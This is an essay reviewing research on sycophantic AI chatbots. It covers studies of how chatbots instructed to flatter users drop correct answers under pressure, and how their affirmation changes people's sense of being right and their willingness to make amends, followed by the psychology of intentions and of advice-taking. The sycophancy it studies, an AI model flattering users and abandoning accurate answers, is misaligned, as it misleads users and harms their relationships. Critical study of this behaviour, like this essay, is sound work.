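People would have some protection against this if they gave higher ratings to chatbots that were right more often. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, made one version mildly sycophantic and another strongly so, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. The researchers then tested how well each version kept to the truth when a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer.

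Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated that version on five-point scales and reported their confidence in their own opinion before and after. The table gives the ratings as differences from the objective version's, adjusted for other factors.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Discussions after which confidence fell |
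|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 9.7% |

The objective version was the most accurate, but people rated it lowest and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. They did not simply reward inaccuracy, because ratings hardly changed between the version without special instructions and the strongly sycophantic one, even though accuracy fell from 60% to 9%. Something about the objective version put people off, perhaps the disagreement or the way it was expressed. Naveed and Fain can't tell which because their instructions changed both.

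They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answer, and no participant had to choose between a true reply and a pleasing one, so the results don't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. The results suggest that developers can learn little from a high rating about whether a chatbot will keep giving a correct answer when a user objects.

Naveed and Fain's results on certainty only partly support the earlier political experiments. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. But each version had only about 50 users, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the four percentage points in the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues. The clearest difference was in how often confidence fell. The odds of a fall were about five times as high with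 the objective version as with the one without special instructions, although the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they examined. Being challenged may affect people's certainty at least as much as being affirmed.

In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revise each after feedback from one of the four versions. People added an average of 15 words after objective feedback and 7 after mildly sycophantic feedback. Another language model rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups.

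### Reassured but undecided

Apart from those emails, these experiments measured feelings and opinions, which can change without a person deciding to do anything. Suppose the woman leaves the conversation feeling understood and 93% sure that she was right. She may still ring her sister because she misses her, or because winning the argument doesn't seem worth three days of silence. If she had become convinced that she was at fault, she might have put off the call out of embarrassment.

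The sense of having talked enough is just as ambiguous, because she would give the same rating in two different situations. She may have made up her mind, in which case the matter is settled until something new happens. Or the conversation may have relieved the discomfort that would otherwise have pushed her towards a decision.

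## What people say they will do after agreeable advice

People who feel reassured by a chatbot might still apologise, so researchers have to ask what they intend to do. Cheng and colleagues asked this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In all three, people whose conduct the AI had endorsed were less willing to make amends than people whose conduct it had criticised. The difference was smallest in the experiment that most resembled ordinary chatbot use.

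### Three experiments

Participants in Studies 2a (804 people) and 2b (801 people) each read one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being the poster. In all four, the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had cleared them. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and is in tears for the rest of the holiday. In another, a fifteen-year-old tells her mother, at her own birthday dinner, that it was her aunt who really raised her.

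Participants then read a single reply. The affirming replies were GPT-4o's own answers and began by saying that the person was not in the wrong. For the disapproving replies, the researchers had GPT-4o keep its usual style but make the same argument as a forum user who had blamed the poster. In the Christmas story, the affirming reply says the man was trying to be considerate, while the disapproving one points out that he could have told his parents privately at a better time.

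For Study 3 of their 2025 preprint, which was about real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, mostly for never having had a conflict "very similar" to any of four examples, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. The researchers chose fairly minor examples in which either side might have had a point. The 800 people in the final sample each discussed a conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as justified, and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathetic.

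Neither version was allowed to suggest an action unless the user asked about a specific one, such as whether to apologise. If the woman who cancelled her sister's dinner had taken part, the chatbot would have told her whether she had behaved well, without suggesting what to do next. Study 3 therefore mostly measured how people respond to a judgement of their behaviour, whereas everyday advice usually also includes a recommendation.

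The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, after affirmation than after disapproval. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Study 2a (imagined) | Study 2b (imagined) | Study 3 (real conflict, live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
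| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Cheng and colleagues also describe the effect on repair in Study 3 as a reduction of roughly 10%. This is a drop in the average rating, not in the share of people who would apologise. Judging by the preprint's regression tables, the average was about 4.7 after the disapproving chatbot and 4.2 after the affirming one, which is still slightly above the middle of the scale.

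The effect on willingness to repair is a Cohen's d of about 0.85 in Study 2a and 0.26 in Study 3, estimated roughly from the widths of the confidence intervals. With a d of 0.26, a randomly chosen person from the disapproving group would be more willing to make amends than one from the affirming group about 57% of the time. In Study 3, the kind of quarrel mattered at least as much as the chatbot. People who had left someone out were 0.67 points more willing to make amends than people who had meddled in someone else's business, after adjusting for which chatbot they had talked to.

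### Why the effect was smaller for real quarrels

Several things changed between the vignettes and the live chat, so we can't tell from the experiments which reduced the effect. Participants in the vignette studies knew only what one paragraph told them about the dispute, and the reply gave them a ready-made opinion on it. Participants in the live chat discussed their own quarrels, so they remembered what happened, knew the other person and may have argued about it for weeks. Some may already have apologised, since the researchers asked about past conflicts.

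The vignettes also came with a forum verdict, which gives some reason to call the affirming reply sycophantic and the disapproving one candid. The quarrels in Study 3 had no such verdict. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the one giving bad advice. Study 3 therefore estimates the effect of endorsement whether or not it was deserved.

Willingness to repair also changed less than people's sense of being right. The effect on repair was about two-thirds the size of the effect on feeling in the right in the vignettes, and slightly less than half in the live chat (Study 3). This would make sense if people have reasons to reconcile that don't depend on who was at fault, such as wanting to see their sister at Christmas.

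The repair rating averages three statements that all begin with "I should", so it measures what people think they ought to do. The woman could agree that she should apologise and still have no plan to ring her sister. Cheng and colleagues call the result an intention to repair, but it is probably closer to a sense of obligation, which comes before an intention.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked for an explanation in the chatbots' messages. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and it raised that person's point of view much less often, in fewer than 10% of its messages. People may be less inclined to make amends when nothing in the conversation reminds them how the other person feels. But the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot discussed the other person separately from whether it sided with the user. To test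 the explanation, they would need a chatbot that takes the user's side while still describing the other person's point of view.

### Tone, source and trust

The effect did not depend noticeably on how the reply sounded or who had supposedly written it. Study 2a included warm and machine-like versions of each reply and found no significant effect of tone on either outcome. The estimate is not very precise, though, and the data are compatible with warmth strengthening the effect of endorsement on repair by as much as 0.65 points or weakening it by as much as 0.22.

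In Study 2b, an AI wrote every reply, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. People thought better of the reply when they believed a person had written it, and rated the source's integrity 1.09 points higher. Yet the supposed source had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore reduce people's trust in it without reducing its influence on them.

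Endorsement lowered willingness to repair more among participants who thought the adviser was objective, by a further 0.52 points for each additional point of perceived objectivity. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that seeming objective makes sycophancy more harmful. But participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, and people tend to call a reply objective if it has convinced them, so being convinced could also have raised the ratings.

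People also preferred the chatbot that took their side. In Study 3 they rated the quality of its responses 0.46 points higher, and their trust in its competence and integrity was higher by similar amounts. They also rated themselves 0.61 points (0.33 to 0.88) more likely to use it again for similar questions. The claim in the paper's title that sycophancy "promotes dependence" relies heavily on this last rating, which only measures what people said they would do. Nobody in these experiments had a chance to use the chatbot again. People were also, in effect, comparing the affirming chatbot with one that had condemned them, and a dislike of being condemned could produce much the same ratings. The experiment described earlier, in which Ibrahim and colleagues let people try a neutral chatbot as well, is stronger evidence that people prefer agreement.

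### The letters

The letters mentioned earlier are the measure closest to behaviour. In them, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after endorsement.

These letters almost certainly come from the vignette studies, the only ones in which Cheng and colleagues describe asking participants to write to the other person. In Study 3, according to the preprint, participants wrote only about their impression of the chatbot. If so, the letters were addressed to fictional characters, such as the sister-in-law, and were never sent. The writers also risked nothing by apologising, whereas the woman in our case might have to listen to her sister's complaints or get no answer.

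The instructions and the order of the tasks make the result harder to interpret. According to the preprint, participants had to write at least two sentences "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". They had just read a reply that answered this question and gave reasons. Many admissions of fault may repeat those reasons, in which case the letters measure much the same thing as the ratings of who was right. Participants also wrote their letters before giving their ratings, so someone who has just written "I'm sorry, I should have waited" may rate her willingness to apologise higher to be consistent.

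Half of the people whose conduct the AI had endorsed still apologised or admitted fault in their letters. An apology can smooth things over without conceding much, and some participants presumably thought they had been wrong whatever the AI told them. The letters show that an AI's reply can change what people choose to write, which a rating scale can't show. But summaries of the research sometimes claim more than that. The abstract of Perry's commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), describes sycophantic AI as distorting "behaviors" as well as judgements, although the experiments recorded no behaviour towards a real person.

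At the end of Study 3, the researchers told all participants that they had assigned the chatbot its stance and that the stance was not a real judgement of them. This protected people from acting on a verdict that might be wrong, but it would also have made a follow-up hard to interpret, because any later apology, or lack of one, would partly reflect the explanation.

### Less willing than whom?

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to repair conflicts. But they compared endorsement only with disapproval and measured willingness only after the advice, so the 0.49-point difference in Study 3 could come from endorsement lowering willingness or from disapproval raising it. Endorsement would account for the whole difference if people's average rating without any advice were 4.7, and disapproval would if it were 4.2.

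The studies left out a neutral group because people tended to hear approval in neutral replies. That reason is fair, but it doesn't explain why there was no group without a chatbot. The vignette studies could have had some participants read the story and give their ratings without seeing any reply.

Their observation about neutral replies also has two possible explanations. People may hear approval in a balanced answer and feel more justified. Or they may keep the opinion they already had and describe the answer as approval because it didn't contradict them. In that case, an openly affirming reply might not change their opinion either.

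The relative effects of endorsement and criticism probably differed between studies. The forum had blamed the poster in every vignette. If participants tended to share that view before they read the reply, endorsement must have had a large effect, because it left them feeling fairly clearly in the right (about 5.3 out of 7 in Study 2a). In Study 3, people described their own quarrels, and most probably began by believing that they were mostly right. Endorsement could add little to that belief, so criticism had more room to change it. This is only a guess from the design, but it would mean that the most realistic study provides the least evidence about the effect of endorsement. In experiments on political opinions that did include a control group, questioning accounted for nearly half of the gap in extremity.

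The disapproving chatbot in Study 3 is also an unrealistic alternative, because it was instructed to find fault with everyone, whereas a candid adviser would side with users who were in the right. Replacing an agreeable chatbot with a candid one would therefore probably raise average willingness to repair by less than 0.49 points, mostly among people who had something to apologise for.

### A comparison with a neutral chatbot

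The preregistered experiment with 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. It tested whether social satisfaction could have been lower in their three-week study because a chatbot that always took people's side gave them a worse opinion of those they were quarrelling with. People did not blame the other person more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot, and they were no worse at considering the other person's perspective.

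The second result challenges the explanation suggested by the chatbots' messages in Study 3. An affirming chatbot may seldom mention the other person's feelings, but its users seem able to think of those feelings unprompted at least as well as users of a neutral chatbot.

The experiment did not measure willingness to make amends, so it doesn't show that affirmation has no effect on it. The woman could blame her sister no more than before and still feel less need to apologise. The experiment also could not rule out small effects. If the researchers divided the 1,099 people evenly between the two chatbots, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.17. If affirmation caused half of the effects in Study 3, its effect on willingness to repair would have a d of about 0.13, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Its effect on feeling in the right would be about 0.3, which the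 experiment would very probably have detected. The result therefore makes a large effect of affirmation on how people assign blame unlikely, if blaming the other person and feeling in the right rise and fall together.

In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported a stronger intention to act on its advice than people with either the neutral or the challenging one. The researchers had chosen topics where the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. They also found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less prosocial and more focused on the user than the advice from the other two.

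Affirmation can make people say they are more ready to follow advice, even compared with neutral advice. It's less clear that affirmation changes what they plan to do, because the advice may match what they already intended. To detect a change, the researchers would have to ask each group about the specific step, in this case ringing her sister, and compare the answers.

### The exchange in *Science*

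*Science* published a letter about the research, together with a reply, on 16 July 2026. In the letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that affirming responses from an AI make people less willing to take corrective action and more trusting of the AI. Meng calls this a causal link to "downstream human behavior", which again describes intentions as behaviour.

*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), a blog post that quotes both letters, reproduces Meng's two main reservations. The first is that popular online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to how people respond to one another in real life, where they are often sycophantic too. The second is that making chatbots less agreeable could make them seem less empathetic and less useful, and discourage people from using them.

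The trust ratings give some support to the second reservation, since people thought less of the chatbot that criticised them. A warm tone might reduce this effect. In Study 2a, according to the preprint, people rated the integrity of a disapproving chatbot 0.41 points higher when its reply was warm, but in the published article this result was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Warmth had no significant effect on willingness to repair, so a chatbot could perhaps criticise people kindly without making the criticism less effective.

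In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues address the first reservation by arguing that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Users may treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so no single comparison fits. The researchers chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users regard AI as impartial. They add that friends and relatives answer under different pressures, including concern for the relationship and their own reputation, and that it is still unknown whether they would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

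Meng's point about baselines was about Study 1's comparison of AI and human replies, but a similar one applies to the effects on willingness to repair. Without a chatbot, the woman might tell a friend about the dinner. A loyal friend might say her sister had overreacted, while one who knew them both might tell her to ring and apologise. The effect of consulting a chatbot depends partly on which of these conversations it replaces. We can't learn this from Study 2b, because the "person" behind the reply was fictional and the wording was the same as the AI's.

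## Why intentions often do not become actions

The woman who cancelled her sister's dinner may come away from a chatbot or a friend intending to apologise and still not ring. Psychologists have studied this intention-behaviour gap for decades, mostly in exercise, diet, contraception and medical screening, because public health programmes rely on people carrying out good intentions. Their figures apply only roughly to family quarrels, but they give some idea of how much a difference in intention is likely to affect behaviour.

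### How large the gap is

*Intention—Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined ten earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, covering 422 studies and 82,107 people in total. The average correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.53. Squaring this gives the share of variance explained, 28%. This means that predicting each person's behaviour from their stated intention, instead of guessing the average for everyone, would reduce the total squared error by 28%. Psychologists call this a large effect, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites other reviews that put the variance explained lower, at 18% to 23%.

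*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports from Sheeran's work that, across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not do so. Among people who did not intend to act, a median of only 7% did. The gap between intention and action therefore consists mainly of people who intend to act but don't.

People are also more likely to act on stronger intentions. Conner and Norman reanalysed a study of almost 1,000 adults who had rated, from 1 to 7, how far they intended to get the recommended amount of exercise each week for a month. Of those at the neutral midpoint, 17% later reported having done it every week. The share rose to 28% at a rating of 5 and 33% at 6, but was only 51% even at 7, the highest rating. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues found an effect of about half a point. If apologies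 followed the same pattern as exercise, a shift of that size near the middle of the scale would change the number of people who apologised by five or six in every hundred.

These studies can't show what happens when somebody else, such as a chatbot, changes a person's intention. People who intend to exercise have often exercised before, and that habit may explain both the intention and the behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. The table shows its result beside two later meta-analyses, as Conner and Norman (2025) summarise them in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*.

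| Experiments | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) | Behaviour ÷ intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, on many kinds of behaviour | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 11, on physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 25, on physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Behaviour changed a third to two-thirds as much as intention did. At those ratios, if the live-chat experiment changed willingness to make amends by a d of about 0.26, the effect on actually making amends would be a d of 0.09 to 0.17.

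That estimate is rough, because a given change in intention doesn't produce a fixed change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that hardly changed intentions (d = 0.07) but still had an effect on behaviour of 0.20. The treatments evidently worked partly by other routes, such as making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. The selection of studies probably distorts the ratios in the other direction. The ratios come only from experiments with a significant effect on intention, and selecting for significance tends to favour experiments where chance inflated that effect, so some of the apparent drop between intention and behaviour may not be real.

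### What gets in the way

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, list forgetting among the main problems in getting started. In one laboratory study they cite, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when the researchers divided their attention. Prestwich and colleagues describe another study in which 70% of participants who had meant to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so said they forgot. Forgetting is a comfortable excuse, so the true share may be lower. It is unlikely to explain our case, since a woman who has not spoken to her sister for three days probably thinks about it often.

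Putting things off seems a more likely problem for her. People procrastinate more over unpleasant tasks, and they have second thoughts at the moment of acting if they failed to foresee how they would feel. Sheeran and Webb cite a study of people who strongly intended to go to an upcoming psychotherapy appointment, in which those who worried more about it were more likely to stay away. The woman may feel ready to apologise while she is typing to a chatbot, but much less ready when she is calling her sister.

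She also needs an opportunity. People tend to miss brief or rare opportunities, especially if they haven't decided how to act. An apology can be a phone call, a text, a visit or a bunch of flowers, and the weekend passes while she is choosing. She also can't control whether her sister picks up the phone. Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention had less effect on behaviour when people had less control over that behaviour.

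Habit also weakens the link between intention and action. If people often do something in the same setting, the setting can trigger the behaviour whatever they intend. Few people apologise often enough for this to apply directly. But the sisters may have a settled way of handling quarrels, in which one sulks and the other eventually gets back in touch. If so, that pattern probably influences what they do more than one conversation with a chatbot does.

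An intention can also change before a person has a chance to act on it. Conner and Norman's 2022 review cites seven studies in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they were stable over time and at 0.27 when they were not. Webb and Sheeran found larger effects on behaviour when the follow-up came within about 11 weeks. Researchers who ask about an intention only once, minutes after a conversation, can't tell whether a change of mind lasts.

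This could matter a good deal for agreeable advice, which may strengthen existing intentions more than it creates new ones. In two studies covered by the 2022 review, intentions that people held with more certainty predicted behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.41 for less certain intentions. Strong intentions are probably also harder to change. If an affirming chatbot makes the woman surer that she should leave things alone, she may be less moved when her mother tells her to ring. If she decides to apologise only because a chatbot challenged her, that intention may be more fragile, since it goes against her initial leaning.

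### Advice that needs no follow-through

"You don't owe her an apology" is easy advice to follow because the woman only has to do nothing. "You should apologise" is harder, because she has to remember, find a moment, get over her embarrassment and call. At the rates in the health studies, about 93 of every 100 people who don't intend to apologise won't, but only 53 of every 100 who intend to apologise will. Counting how many people followed the advice would therefore make agreeable advice look more persuasive, even if both kinds had persuaded people equally well.

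The gap between intention and action also limits the harm an agreeable chatbot can do by talking people out of apologising, because about half of them would not have apologised anyway.

The asymmetry depends on whether the person was already inclined to act. Suppose the woman wants to tell her sister that she won't be coming for Christmas, or to resign from her job. An agreeable reply would then encourage her to act, but she may never do so. A candid reply, such as "leave it for a week", would be easier to follow because she would only have to wait. Delay gives some protection against bad advice to act, but less when the act takes only seconds, such as sending an angry text that the chatbot might have drafted for her.

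Doing nothing can also take effort. A woman who always gives in first would need some resolve to stay silent. Conner and Norman's 2025 review describes a meta-analysis of experiments that changed people's attitudes. In it, treatments meant to increase a behaviour changed what people did more than treatments meant to reduce one. Stopping something may well be harder than starting it, so advice is easy to follow when it matches what the person would do without making an effort.

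### What becomes of a 15-point difference

An invented example shows how much the gap between intention and action can shrink an effect. In it, 60% of people intend to apologise after candid advice and 45% after sycophantic advice. Half of those who intend to apologise do so, as do 7% of the rest. These rates are close to those in the health studies. The table shows the results for 100 people in each group.

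| Out of 100 people | Candid advice | Sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to apologise | 60 | 45 |
| Intend to and do | 30 | 22.5 |
| Don't intend to but do | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Apologise in total | 32.8 | 26.4 |

The 15-point difference in intention becomes a difference of about 6.5 points in action. We can get the same answer more quickly:

difference in action = difference in intention × (share of intenders who act − share of non-intenders who act)

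The candid chatbot increased apologies by 15 × (0.50 − 0.07), or 6.45 percentage points. Yet only 32.8% of its users did what it recommended, compared with 73.6% of the sycophantic chatbot's users if that chatbot told everyone to leave things alone.

A difference of 6.5 points would matter to the families concerned, but it is hard to detect. Researchers usually want enough participants for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each group is approximately:

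n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Researchers would need about 170 people per group to detect the difference in intention, 60% against 45%, but about 780 per group to detect the difference in apologies. If a fifth of participants didn't answer the follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 975 per group. An experiment with 400 per group, roughly the size of the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference in apologies.

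The example may also be too optimistic, because both of its rates come from behaviours other than apologising. Other people can prompt an apology in ways that don't apply to cancer screening. A sister may ring first, or a parent may insist on peace before a wedding, and people who had no plan to apologise then do so. If 20% of those who didn't intend to apologise did so anyway, the difference would fall to 4.5 points, and researchers would need nearly 1,800 people per group.

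The calculation also assumes that people persuaded by the candid chatbot would follow through as often as people who already intended to apologise. If their new intentions were weaker and only 30% of them followed through, the difference would be about 3.5 points and the study would need about 2,700 people per group. A follow-up study with a few hundred participants could therefore easily miss a small effect on behaviour, though finding no difference would be good evidence against a large one.

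### Planning the moment

Implementation intentions are very simple, and they are among the most thoroughly tested ways to help people do what they intend. An ordinary intention has the form "I will do X". An implementation intention adds when, where and how, in the form "when Y happens, I will do X". For the woman it might be, "When I've cleared away supper on Sunday, I'll ring her and say sorry for cancelling so late."

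Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half planned how to collect it, and the others planned how to spend it. Of those who planned how to collect the coupon, 80% did so, compared with 50% of those who planned how to spend it. The first group were also quicker to recognise words connected with the route, such as "corridor", in a seemingly unrelated task. This suggests that linking an action to a cue helps people notice the cue and then act without having to decide again.

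Planning appears to help people achieve their goals, but the estimated benefit has shrunk considerably as evidence has accumulated. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65 on goal achievement. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist's online guide, *Implementation intentions*, reports an effect of 0.27 for behaviour and an average of 0.36 across all outcomes. It adds that one method of correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies, reduces the overall average to 0.15.

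If half of the people who intend to apologise would do so without a plan, a plan with an effect of 0.27 would raise that share to about 61%, and one with an effect of 0.15 would raise it to about 56%. In the invented example, if everyone who intended to apologise also made a plan, the difference between candid and sycophantic advice would grow from 6.5 points to between 7 and 8, because a plan helps only those who already have the intention. Sheeran and colleagues likewise found that plans worked better for strongly motivated people.

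A chatbot that said "you owe her an apology" and then asked "when will you ring?" might change behaviour more than the live-chat study implies, since the chatbots there volunteered no next steps. It might also ask how the user would feel if the two of them still weren't speaking at Christmas. People are more likely to carry out an intention if they expect to regret failing to, and Conner and Norman's 2022 review cites studies in which asking about that regret strengthened the link between intention and behaviour. The effect appeared only when the question about regret came before the one about intention.

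Plans of the same form can serve the opposite purpose just as well. For example, an agreeable chatbot could help someone write the plan "If she rings, I'll let it go to voicemail."

### Whether praise can take the place of the act

Besides changing what people intend, reassurance might make them less likely to carry out an intention they already have. One possible reason comes from *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer et al., 2009). According to Sheeran and Webb's summary, someone is less likely to carry out an intention if it serves a goal of being a certain kind of person and other people notice it. Their explanation is that she already feels she is that kind of person, so the act seems less necessary.

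Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she has decided to apologise, and it replies that this shows what a caring sister she is. If she wanted to apologise in order to be a caring sister, the praise would give her some sense of being one before she had rung anyone. Her stated intention would be as strong as ever, so a rating scale would not detect the effect. Suppose also, in the invented figures, that such praise reduced the share who follow through from 50% to 40% among users of the sycophantic chatbot. About 22% of them would then apologise, compared with 33% after candid advice. The difference in action would be 11 points instead of 6.5, even though intentions in each group were unchanged.

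There are reasons to doubt that this happens much. The effect in the 2009 work depended on other people noticing, and a chatbot may not count as other people. The woman may also care less about being a good sister than about having her sister back, which praise cannot give her. Sheeran and Webb also review evidence that points the other way. People for whom exercise was an important part of their identity were better at carrying out their intentions to exercise. Programmes that encouraged people to monitor their progress also worked better when people reported it publicly, for instance at group weighing sessions. These findings are compatible with the 2009 one if recognition is harmful when given for a plan but helpful when given for something already done. In that case, the chatbot should wait to congratulate the woman until she has made the phone call.

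The second possible reason is moral licensing, the idea that people feel freer to behave less well after doing something good. The woman has spent half an hour thinking about her sister's feelings and may have admitted that she was thoughtless. If that feels like a good deed, she may think she has done enough. But a candid chatbot could make her feel this way at least as easily as an agreeable one, because admitting fault to a critic is rather like doing penance. Moral licensing is therefore a risk of talking to any chatbot about a quarrel, and it gives little reason to expect worse behaviour after sycophantic advice in particular.

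A related idea, self-licensing, fits agreeable advice better. Sheeran and Webb use the term for people who undermine their own intentions by finding reasons to justify an exception. This tends to happen when people want one thing and feel they should do another. The woman feels she should ring but would much prefer not to, so she needs only a decent excuse. An affirming chatbot will readily supply one, perhaps by telling her that she has had an exhausting week and deserves some peace. The studies Sheeran and Webb cite deal mainly with indulgences such as food, so it is only a guess that self-licensing works the same way for apologies.

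The chatbot experiments described so far did not test any of these mechanisms. Comparing people who intended to apologise after each kind of advice would not be a fair test either. If candid advice persuades some reluctant people to apologise, the people in that group who intend to do so will include more who are still unsure, and they are less likely to follow through whatever the chatbot says next. Researchers could instead wait until people had said they meant to apologise, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that praised the decision, one that offered an excuse for delay or one that merely acknowledged what they had said. A week later, they could check who had rung to apologise.

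## How people weigh advice that matches what they already think

Psychologists were measuring how people use advice long before chatbots existed. They mostly asked people to estimate quantities, because numerical answers let them measure exactly how far someone moved. In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves. Someone who first says 100, sees 120 and settles on 106 has moved 6 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, adopting it gives 1, and averaging the two estimates gives 0.5.

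### Why people keep close to their own view

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and offered a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were other students who knew about as much as the participants, so averaging the two dates would have been sensible. Instead, participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, meaning they moved 27% of the way toward the adviser's date. In the paper's sample question, the participant dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser to 1830. A weight of 0.27 would lead to a final answer of about 1885, whereas the average of the two dates is within two years of the correct answer, 1869.

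Even this small shift cut the average error from 56 years to 45. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already used the term "egocentric discounting" for the tendency to favour one's own opinion. It is one of the main findings in this field, which Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making*. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) cites that review for the point that people particularly resist advice they didn't ask for. Chatbot users have asked for advice, so they may be more receptive to it than most people.

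Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. In his experiment, participants who knew more history gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. A chatbot does give reasons, but the woman who cancelled her sister's dinner has years of memories to weigh against them, which probably make her view hard to change. Yaniv also cites a review of genetic counselling, in which people's intentions before the counselling were the best predictor of their decisions about having children.

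### Near and distant advice

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice by adding years to each participant's estimate or subtracting them. The better-informed participants gave a weight of 0.31 to advice 15 to 20 years away and 0.23 to advice 70 to 75 years away. The distant advice still moved their estimates further, by about 17 years compared with five or six, because the gap was so much larger. A candid adviser who flatly contradicts the woman might likewise shift her opinion more than one who adds a mild reservation, even if she gives the advice less weight.

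Yaniv concluded that people give advice steadily less weight the further it is from their own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that this is wrong for advice very close to the first estimate. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and received advice that differed from their own figure by 5% to 75%. When the advice was nearest, they kept their first estimate about 80% of the time, probably because they saw no real difference between the two numbers. Across the six experiments, the weight people gave advice rose until the advice differed from their estimate by about 64%, then declined slightly, though the decline was not statistically significant in the combined data.

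### When the adviser agrees

The weight on advice can't be calculated when the adviser repeats the participant's estimate, and it is unreliable when the advice is very close to that estimate. A participant who first says 100, hears 101 and rounds up to 105 has moved five times the distance to the advice, a weight of 5. Schultze and colleagues kept the advice in their sixth experiment, on the calorie content of foods, at least two calories away from each participant's estimate so that the two never matched. Studies that rely on this measure therefore can't show the effect of full agreement, the case that matters most for sycophancy.

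Schultze and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the advice. Confidence rose most when the advice was closest to their own answer. In the first experiment, it no longer rose measurably once the advice was more than 35% to 40% away. Regressions from three of the experiments imply that advice 5% away raised confidence by roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points. Participants who kept their answer had still used the advice, because it made them surer of that answer.

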